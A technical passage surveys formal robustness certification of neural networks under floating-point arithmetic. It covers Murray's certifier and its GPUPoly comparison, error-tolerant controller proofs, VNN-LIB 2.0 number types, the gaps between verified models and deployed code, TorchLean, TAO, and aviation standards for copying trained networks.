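On MNIST, the worst-case bounds lose 24 of 9,574 certificates, and the measurements recover 15 of these. On CIFAR-10, the bounds lose 2,722 of 4,612, and the measurements recover about half. The proof has to allow for errors that may never occur, so it can lose true certificates. Most of the lost certificates were probably true, because Murray's earlier search found no false ones on the three image models at these radii.

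CIFAR-10 loses so much mainly because its inputs are large compared with the radius. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, whereas the drop Lε that the real-number proof allows for grows with ε. The starting length r₀ is about 207 times ε for CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε for EMNIST-ByClass. The two networks have the same hidden layers, but EMNIST-ByClass loses only 1.16 percentage points.

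Width matters less. When Murray widened the hidden layers of the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, but with float64 measurements it never exceeded 1.4 points.

The floating-point format has a much larger effect. Networks that run in float64 lose no certificates, while in float16 the certifier can't certify any inputs. It can't analyse the CIFAR-10 network in float16 because the first layer has 3,072 inputs, which makes nu 1.5. For the float32 models altered to have large rounding errors, it certifies nothing at the standard radii. It also rejects every false certificate that Murray found.

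The certifier is fast enough to run on whole test sets. It computes the operator norms once per model, which takes from 5.5 seconds for MNIST to about three minutes for HIGGS-1024. On a laptop processor, each input then takes 2 to 8 milliseconds with the worst-case bounds and 5 to 16 milliseconds with the measurements.

### Comparison with GPUPoly

Murray compared the certifier with ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich. According to Murray, ERAN is the only other public tool that is sound for floating-point execution and has handled networks of this size. Its GPUPoly component runs DeepPoly, a linear-bounds method, on a graphics processor. DeepPoly bounds a neuron by substituting the bounds of earlier layers until only the network's inputs remain. GPUPoly allows for the network's rounding by widening every product in this substitution by one unit in the last place.

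GPUPoly widens each product to cover rounding error in the format it calculates in, so it has to calculate in float32 to certify a float32 network. Its outward rounding then accumulates so quickly that it certifies almost nothing on four of the five image models. Murray considered this comparison unfair and built a modified version that calculates in float64 but widens each product by a float32 rounding error. This version largely ignores the float32 errors in additions, so it isn't sound for float32 and certifies more than a sound version would.

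The next table gives the percentage of test inputs that each method certified and found correctly classified. Murray's float32 figures include the float64 measurements.

| Model | Murray, real-number | Murray, float32 | DeepPoly, real-number | Modified GPUPoly, float32 | Original GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
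| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly does better than Murray's certifier over the reals but far worse in float32. Murray attributes this to where each method adds its rounding errors. Murray's certifier subtracts the total rounding error from the margin once, whereas GPUPoly widens every product in its substitution, and the widening compounds with the network's depth and width.

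The comparison has two opposing biases. GPUPoly limits the change in each pixel instead of the Euclidean distance, so Murray gave it a smaller region inside the original one, which makes verification easier. But all five networks were trained for certification with Lipschitz constants, which suits Murray's method. The results don't show how the two methods would compare on ordinarily trained networks.

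The modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per input on a data-centre graphics processor. Murray's certifier was 11 to 26 times as fast on a laptop, even including the time to compute the norms.

### What Rocq has checked

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. The checked results include the overflow conditions, the deviation bounds, the certification condition, both uses of float64 measurements and the method for computing operator norms. The proofs take some standard properties of operator norms as axioms. Murray developed the proofs with the AI tools Claude Code and ChatGPT, then audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. Rocq checks that the theorems follow from the definitions and axioms, but not that the definitions describe the intended network.

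The Rocq proof covers sums added from left to right. The extension to every order relies on the textbook argument about counting roundings, which is simple but isn't part of the checked proof. The version for flushed subnormal numbers is also proved only on paper.

The program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Its real-number part exactly reproduces the outputs of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier on their three image models, and Murray audited the floating-point part by hand. An error in the code could still produce a false certificate. The obvious remedy is to extract a program directly from the Rocq proof, which Murray leaves for future work.

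### Controllers that run in a loop

A rounding error in a classifier affects one prediction, but one in a controller can matter at every later step, because the controller's output changes the physical system, which changes the next input. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) carries real-number proofs over to such systems. Its networks run in fixed-point arithmetic, but the argument applies to any arithmetic whose error can be bounded.

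Their introductory example is a robot at distance p from a wall. At the start of each cycle of length T, a controller chooses a velocity v towards the wall. If v can't be negative, the rule "choose any v with Tv ≤ p" keeps the robot from hitting the wall over the reals. Once the robot reaches the wall, the only permitted velocity is 0, and any positive error causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because errors can still push the robot forward and it can never back away.

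If the robot can reverse, a safe rule exists. Suppose the error in v is at most δ. The controller then has to choose v so that

p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0.

If p is at or above zero when a cycle starts, it is still at or above zero when the cycle ends, whatever the error. By induction, the robot never hits the wall. The proof doesn't have to add up the errors over time, because every cycle starts from the robot's actual position and allows for the full error again. Teuber and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on fixed-point controllers, which guaranteed safety only for a limited time.

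One approach is to model the problem as a game between a Demon that chooses the control actions and an Angel that chooses the errors. The first step is to check that the control rule always leaves the Demon a safe action. The second is to prove that the network always outputs one. Existing real-number verifiers can do this if the property includes the error as an extra variable.

One controller for the robot sets the velocity to v = M − 100/(p + 10), a simple formula standing in for a network. With M = 10, the robot stops exactly at the wall, which is safe only in exact arithmetic. Lowering M to 9.5 makes it back away from the wall at a speed of 0.5 there. With T = 1, the robot then stays safe despite an error of 0.25 in the measured position and another 0.25 in the velocity, because even in the worst case it still backs away at about 0.006.

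Teuber and colleagues then use the proved error allowance to choose the arithmetic. A 32-bit version of this controller has an error of at most 0.0000054, far below the allowed 0.25, and takes 68 processor cycles. Daisy, a tool that chooses the width of each number to meet a given error bound, produced a version that uses at most 17 bits and takes 30 cycles. Murray calculates the deviation for a given network and format, whereas here the proof sets the largest allowed deviation before the format is chosen.

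They applied the method to networks for cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance. An existing cruise control rule had been proved safe over the reals but, as with the robot, it allowed situations in which only braking at exactly the maximum rate would prevent a crash. They had to revise the rule and prove the new one safe. Verifying the network then took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes when errors were ignored. For the two collision avoidance networks, the time rose from 18.9 to 27.5 minutes and from 15.8 to 19.1 minutes.

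Daisy reduced the total number of bits in these networks by only 2 to 6 per cent compared with using a single bit width throughout, a much smaller gain than for the robot. It took between 1.5 and 2 hours for each network. The cruise control networks have about 12,000 parameters. The guarantee also depends on the physical model and on the tools that generate and compile the code.

Some of these controllers choose among a few actions, such as braking or accelerating, by taking the highest score. Their margins are zero on the boundaries between actions, so no deviation bound can guarantee that the choice stays the same there. Teuber and colleagues instead prove that any action the errors could cause is still safe, so a controller can be safe even where its prediction isn't robust.

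### Properties with no margin

The transfer argument uses up part of the margin, so it can't carry over a property that has no margin, such as two outputs always being equal. Over the reals their difference is 0, but the deviation bound shows only that the floating-point difference is at most 2D. The outputs may still be equal in floating point, for example if the program computes both with the same operations in the same order, but proving this requires an argument about those operations.

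Monotonicity fails for a related reason. Over the reals, SoftSign is strictly increasing, but its rise between two close inputs can be arbitrarily small. A deviation bound D therefore proves only that the computed function never falls by more than 2D as its input grows. Near 15, SoftSign's two roundings give a D of about 1.1 × 10^-7, which allows a fall of about 2.2 × 10^-7. The earlier example's fall of about 6 × 10^-8 is within this limit.

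A weaker version of the property carries over. Near 15, SoftSign has a slope of about 1/256, so if two inputs there are at least 0.0001 apart, their real-number outputs differ by at least about 3.9 × 10^-7. That is more than 2D, so the computed outputs are in the right order. This may be enough for applications where smaller input differences have no meaning.

If the exact property matters, the proof has to deal with the rounded operations directly or, for a function of one variable, check every float32 input.

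## What a certificate says about a running system

A certificate applies to a written specification, which may not define the arithmetic the network uses. In VNN-LIB 1.0, users can require an input to be at least 2.9, but they can't specify whether the network computes with real numbers or in float32. The ONNX file doesn't specify this either, because it labels the weights as float32 without defining which outputs a program must compute from them.

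### One query in two versions

Take the two-neuron network at the input (3, 1) with ε = 0.1 in each coordinate. The query describes a counterexample, which is an input in this square where B scores at least as high as A. In VNN-LIB 1.0, names beginning with X stand for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs:

```
(assert (>= X0 2.9))
(assert (<= X0 3.1))
(assert (>= X1 0.9))
(assert (<= X1 1.1))
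(assert (>= Y1 Y0))
```

In VNN-LIB 2.0, the author first declares the network, with a type and a shape for its input and its output. After a line that gives the version, the query becomes:

```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,2]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 2.9))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 3.1))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.9))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.1))
(assert (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0]))
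```

To ask about the real-valued network f instead, the author replaces `float32` with `real` in both declarations.

Suppose a verifier reports that no counterexample exists. For the 1.0 query, this result has no official meaning, and in practice it applies to whichever function the verifier's developers chose, usually f. For the float32 query, it means that no pair of float32 numbers meets all five conditions when the network computes in float32. For the `real` query, it means that no pair of real numbers meets them when f computes the scores. Whoever writes a `real` query accepts that the result may not hold when the network runs.

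Even the decimals in the query need a definition. Float32 cannot represent 0.9 exactly, and the nearest float32 number is slightly smaller. If 0.9 in the query stands for that number, the region contains a value of the second input that lies outside the exact square.

### The part that VNN-LIB leaves to ONNX

Roy and colleagues handle such questions with what they call a network theory, a list of definitions that VNN-LIB needs but that depend on the model format. It gives the available number types and the values each contains, defines comparison and arithmetic for each type, and assigns to every model file the mathematical function that the model computes. Each version of ONNX's operation set would have its own network theory, which a verifier would select by the version number in the model file.

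This separation let Roy and colleagues define the meaning of every VNN-LIB query, and formalise it in the proof assistant Agda, although ONNX has no formal semantics. The definitions are complete only once somebody supplies the theory. For `real`, this is fairly easy, because the theory replaces every number type with ℝ and every model with its real-valued function. For `float32`, the theory has to specify one of the many functions that IEEE 754 allows. Declaring `float32` fixes the format of the inputs and outputs, but not the order of additions, the use of fused multiply-adds or the treatment of subnormal numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX doesn't record the order of operations.

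The network theory assigns one output to each input, so it suits the fixed-order target but not the any-order target, which has a set of outputs for each input and would need a different interface. A single query also cannot compare f with the float32 network, because a query that uses `real` must use it for every variable. A deviation bound therefore has to come from outside VNN-LIB.

Daggitt (2025) announced the new version in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, along with libraries that parse queries and check their types. Roy and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the teams behind several leading verifiers had committed to supporting it and that VNN-COMP 2026 would include benchmarks in the new format. A verifier that can parse the `float32` type still needs a method for reasoning about float32 arithmetic. The standard includes a command for verifiers to report which kinds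 of query they accept, so a tool that handles only real arithmetic can decline queries that use other types.

The missing ONNX definitions may come from SONNX, a working group formed in 2024 to write a safety-related profile, a restricted part of ONNX with precise rules. The group had announced no release date for the profile when Roy and colleagues wrote. Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, a 2026 company announcement, lists Airbus, Thales and ONERA among the members and describes two accepted papers, one on single operations and one on whole graphs.

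*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* is the public code for the paper on operations. Each operation has an abstract mathematical definition and a detailed program, both written in the verification language Why3, with a proof that the program implements the definition. A tool translates the program into C. A matrix product in C has to add its terms in some order, so code of this kind could define a fixed-order target. Critical Software proposes the code as a trusted reference for testing faster implementations. A faster kernel that adds the terms in another order may give different bits, so such a test would need a tolerance.

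Precise definitions also have drawbacks. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) call the profile promising but object that fixing each operation's algorithm rules out hardware-specific optimisations and makes the code much slower. They are from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, and Valot also co-wrote a paper on the profile.

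### From the trained weights to the prediction

Even a clear query covers only the network in the file. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the differences between that network and the program that runs. A certificate applies to a prediction only if the certificate's assumptions hold at every step from the file to the running program.

The weights are the easiest part to check. The deployed weights must equal the verified ones bit for bit, and anyone with both files can compare checksums. The helicopter in the paper by Valot and colleagues has no sensor to measure how heavy it is, so a small network estimates this at take-off from flight measurements. When the onboard computer powers on, it checks the network's weights against a stored checksum before it runs the network. The developers also considered how to copy the weights without changing them. Hexadecimal floating-point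 numbers in the C code preserve every bit. Raw bytes do too, if both computers store bytes in the same order or a program swaps them.

The export to ONNX is harder to check. Some exporters run the network once and record the operations, so they can miss a branch that this run didn't take. *TorchLean* also lists errors that still produce a usable file, such as a wrong padding rule or a wrong attention mask. A verifier can then prove a true property of the wrong network. Developers can compare the original and exported networks on test inputs, which may reveal an error but can't rule one out. According to the ONNX project's security documentation, loading a model doesn't run ONNX's own checker, so developers have to run it themselves, and a model that passes can still contain operations that break the specification.

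If the deployed program runs the exported file, an export error may harm the network's accuracy but doesn't invalidate the certificate. The certificate may not apply if developers verify one file and build the product from another. After export, Valot and colleagues replaced their network's sigmoids and ReLUs with a function that cuts values off at 0 and 1, because exponentials are slow and a ReLU's output has no upper limit. The changed network computes a different function and may need further training, so a proof about the exported network wouldn't cover it.

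Software can also rewrite a network just before running it. It commonly merges batch normalisation, a layer that at prediction time multiplies each value by one constant and adds another, into the convolution before it. If the convolution has a weight w and the multiplying constant is s, the merged weight should be sw, which usually has too many digits for float32. The software rounds it, so even in exact real arithmetic, the merged network no longer computes f. The certificate should therefore be about the merged network. The software's developers can document such rewrites, and a user who can save the rewritten graph can verify that graph instead of the original.

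Whether a property holds in float32 can also depend on details that appear only in a library's source code, such as how it computes softmax. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. For the scores 100 and 99, both exponentials overflow in float32, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. Subtracting 100 from both scores first doesn't change the exact answer, and a library that does this returns about 0.73 and 0.27.

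The software then picks a kernel for each operation. A certificate for the fixed-order target has to name the kernel, while one for the any-order target holds for any kernel that only reorders additions. A proof about f needs a deviation bound valid for the kernel. PyTorch and Keras let users fix the choice of algorithm, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that ONNX Runtime doesn't. Its users would have to find out from the supplier which algorithm it uses, or infer it from experiments.

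The processor then has to carry out each addition and multiplication as IEEE 754 requires, in the mode that the certificate assumes. Customers can test this only in part, because a float32 addition has 2^64 possible pairs of operands, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The manufacturer knows the circuit and is much better placed to prove it correct.

The certificate also depends on an assumption about the inputs, because it describes the numbers that reach the network and a system usually transforms its measurements first. The helicopter's software rescales each measurement to lie between 0 and 1. Valot and colleagues give example ranges of 0 to 6,000 metres for altitude and 0 to 90 metres per second for speed. With these ranges, a radius of 0.01 in every input allows changes of up to 60 metres in altitude and 0.9 metres per second in speed. The verifier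 does not analyse this conversion, though the engineers who write the preprocessing code can check it.

Cordeiro and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. One of their examples is a yes-or-no input that the software encodes as 1 or 0. Verifiers often treat it as any number between 0 and 1, because handling many separate cases is slow. A proof for the whole interval still covers both possible inputs, but a counterexample at 0.97 is not an input the system could receive. They propose including the preprocessing in the specification, as the language Vehicle does, and letting a compiler produce the query. Preprocessing can matter more than rounding. They cite a study of whole image-recognition systems, including camera noise and image processing, that found a 6 per cent difference in accuracy.

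### A system that lists its assumptions

*TorchLean* doesn't remove these assumptions, but it makes many of them explicit. Its users can evaluate a network's graph in several kinds of arithmetic, each with its own basis for trust:

| Arithmetic | Use | Basis for trusting it |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | stating theorems and proving derivatives correct | mathematical definition |
| Intervals and linear bounds | covering a whole region of inputs | proofs for the supported operations |
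| Real arithmetic with rounding after each step | bounding rounding errors | mathematical definition |
| Executable float32 | computing actual bits, including infinities and NaN | definition in Lean, with proofs for the basic operations |
| Lean's built-in floating point | fast execution | assumption or testing |
| Graphics processor kernels | fast execution | assumption or testing |

Lean proofs connect the executable float32 arithmetic to the rounded real arithmetic, as long as no infinity or NaN occurs, but they don't extend to a physical processor. For each GPU kernel, *TorchLean* records the assumption that the kernel's output approximately equals the float32 result defined in Lean, subject to conditions that include the data layout, rounding mode and reduction order.

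"Approximately" is too weak for a certificate unless someone states a tolerance for each kernel and works out its effect on the scores.

Lean's executable float32 arithmetic is too slow for most practical work. In one experiment, a search for counterexamples to a controller's stability took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds in executable float32, roughly 80,000 times as long. Experiments with bound propagation therefore used faster arithmetic. On 30 MNIST problems in the VNN-COMP format, Lean's own methods proved up to 6 properties safe, while an outside program found bounds for 13. *TorchLean* accepts outside results only after Lean replays the calculation. In these runs the replay used Lean's built-in floating point, so the 6 proofs depend on the assumption that this arithmetic behaves as expected.

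### Three certificates for one image

A certificate can list its assumptions in the same way. Suppose x is an MNIST image that a float32 ReLU network classifies as a 7, and each pixel may change by at most 1/10. Each certificate below identifies the network by the checksum of its weights and describes the network's inputs after any preprocessing.

For the real-number target, the certificate reads:

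> For every x′ in ℝ⁷⁸⁴ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 1/10 for all i, and for every digit j other than 7, f₇(x′) > fⱼ(x′).

A real-number certificate assumes that the model file's operations have their usual mathematical meaning and that the verifier controlled its own rounding errors. Any change to the weights voids the certificate, including merging a batch normalisation layer into another layer. Moving the model to a new processor doesn't void it, because the certificate doesn't cover how the model is executed.

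For the fixed-order target, let P be the function that one compiled program computes:

> For every x′ in F⁷⁸⁴ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 1/10 for all i, and for every digit j other than 7, P₇(x′) > Pⱼ(x′).

The inequality is an IEEE comparison, so it fails if either score is NaN. The assumptions now include the compiled program, the library versions, the processor and its settings, and the batch size. A library update or a different batch size voids the certificate unless someone shows that the program still returns the same bits.

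For the any-order target, let T stand for a choice of reduction order for every sum in the network:

> For every x′ in F⁷⁸⁴ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 1/10 for all i, for every T, and for every digit j other than 7, f̂₇(x′, T) > f̂ⱼ(x′, T).

Because this holds for every pair of x′ and T, the certificate remains valid if the order of additions changes between images or between runs on the same image. The certificate applies only if the program rounds every product and every addition of two numbers to float32. It therefore does not cover programs that use Winograd's method, TF32, or matrix units that add several numbers at once. It covers fused multiply-adds only if the proof allows for them.

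A verifier for f can still produce the any-order certificate using a deviation bound D that holds for every order. The certificate should then state D and the conditions under which D is valid, so that an engineer who changes the system can tell whether those conditions still hold.

### Checks while the system runs

All three certificates cover images close to x. A new photograph will almost never lie within 1/10 of a certified test image in all 784 pixels, so certificates for a test set apply to hardly any of the inputs a system later receives. A system can instead run the certifier on each new input, which takes Murray's program only milliseconds. The result shows that nearby inputs get the same predicted class, but not that the class is correct.

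If a property covers a whole operating range, the system only has to check that its input lies within that range. A component of the helicopter software does this by marking the weight estimate as invalid when the flight measurements break a set of rules.

Another kind of check addresses the assumptions about weights, software and hardware. *TAO*, the system by Yao and colleagues that bounds each operation's rounding error separately, lets customers challenge the results of a company that runs a model for them. The model's owner first publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the weights and the graph. The company then runs the model on any hardware and publishes a fingerprint of the input and output. The result becomes final unless somebody reruns the model and objects within a set time.

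In a dispute, the company divides the network into parts, and the challenger picks the first part where the two runs differ too much. They repeat this within the chosen part until a single operation remains. With ten parts per round, a network of 1,000 operations needs three rounds. The two sides agree on the inputs to the remaining operation, so a computer can calculate a bound on its rounding error and reject any output outside that bound. If the output lies inside the bound, a committee can rerun the operation on its own machines and vote, using tighter limits.

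Yao and colleagues set those limits by running each model on several kinds of graphics processor with 50 inputs, taking the largest differences they found for each operation, and multiplying them by three. No untampered run in a sample of 1,000 inputs exceeded the limits. Attackers who altered intermediate results but stayed within the limits never changed a prediction, even when Yao and colleagues tripled the limits. In normal use, the system adds about 0.3 per cent to the response time of Qwen3-8B.

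*TAO* supports a certificate by providing evidence that the company used the right weights and graph, since a secret switch to a smaller model or a narrower number format would usually cause differences far beyond rounding error. But *TAO* gives no information about inputs that nobody has run, and it can't detect a wrong prediction caused by rounding in an honest run. For example, ordinary float32 operations make the certificates for Murray's altered classifiers false, but an honest run of one of these classifiers would still pass *TAO*'s check.

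The two methods could work together if the proof covered every output that the check accepts. A verifier would have to show that the class stays the same even when each operation deviates by its full limit. With worst-case rounding bounds, such a proof is impossible for many inputs to the text models, because attacks within those bounds succeeded. The measured limits are far tighter, which makes a proof more plausible, but the failure of attacks within them doesn't prove that the class can't change.

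### Exact and approximate copies in aviation

Aviation regulators face the same question when a manufacturer trains a network on one computer and installs it on another. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published a second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are preparing a joint standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but Valot and colleagues still described work on it as ongoing in August 2026.

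*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains that the two documents require developers to write an unambiguous description of the trained model and show that the installed version preserves its meaning. Neither document prescribes a method or requires identical bits, and both cover only systems whose failure would have less severe consequences.

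The 2025 paper distinguishes four levels of detail for the description. SL0, the least detailed, gives mathematical functions over the real numbers and corresponds to the real-number target. SL1 adds the number format and overflow behaviour but allows additions in any order, so a proof based on it would have to cover every order. SL2 adds the order of every operation and the approximations for functions such as the exponential. SL3 also fixes the rounding direction, the use of fused multiply-adds and the precision of intermediate results, and it corresponds to the fixed-order target. Valot and colleagues place ONNX roughly at SL0, because it names number formats but doesn't define what happens when a result is out of range.

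Their 2025 method allows an approximate copy of the network and calculates how far its outputs can differ from the original's and still meet the requirements. An earlier version of the helicopter weight estimator had a mean absolute error of 0.053 on rescaled weights, and the limit was 0.07, so the error stays within the limit if no prediction changes by more than 0.017. The strictest of the eight requirements allowed a change of 0.008. On 4,288 samples, the float32 version on the helicopter's processor differed from the original by at most 0.0000007. A float16 version also passed, with a largest difference of 0.003, but a bfloat16 version failed with 0.02.

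The allowed change works like a deviation bound, except that the developers measured the differences on samples and left a proof to future research. The allowed change also applies only to averages over a test set. A robustness certificate for a classifier would need the deviation to be less than half the smallest margin in the region it certifies.

The 2026 paper instead requires the installed network to return exactly the same bits as the trained one. The developers compared the two on their test set for nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight matched. The exception was a float32 version whose compiler had inserted fused multiply-adds. The same code matched when compiled with the strict IEEE 754 option. Exact copying, which the 2025 paper called "a quite hard constraint", is much easier for a small network in generated C code on a simple processor than for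 one that relies on a graphics library.

Exact copying lets the developers reuse the accuracy they measured on the trained network. A fixed-order certificate would also carry over if the bits matched on every input in the certified region, but agreement on the 2,110 test samples doesn't establish that they do.

One of the helicopter requirements already has the form of a certificate. For every possible input, increasing all the rescaled measurements by the smallest representable step must change the output by less than 0.001. The developers tested this on samples and calculated a 99 per cent confidence limit, which the float32 version met, but a proof would have to cover every input. A deviation bound D slightly below 0.0005 over the whole input range would be enough by the earlier formula, Lδ + 2D, unless L is very large.
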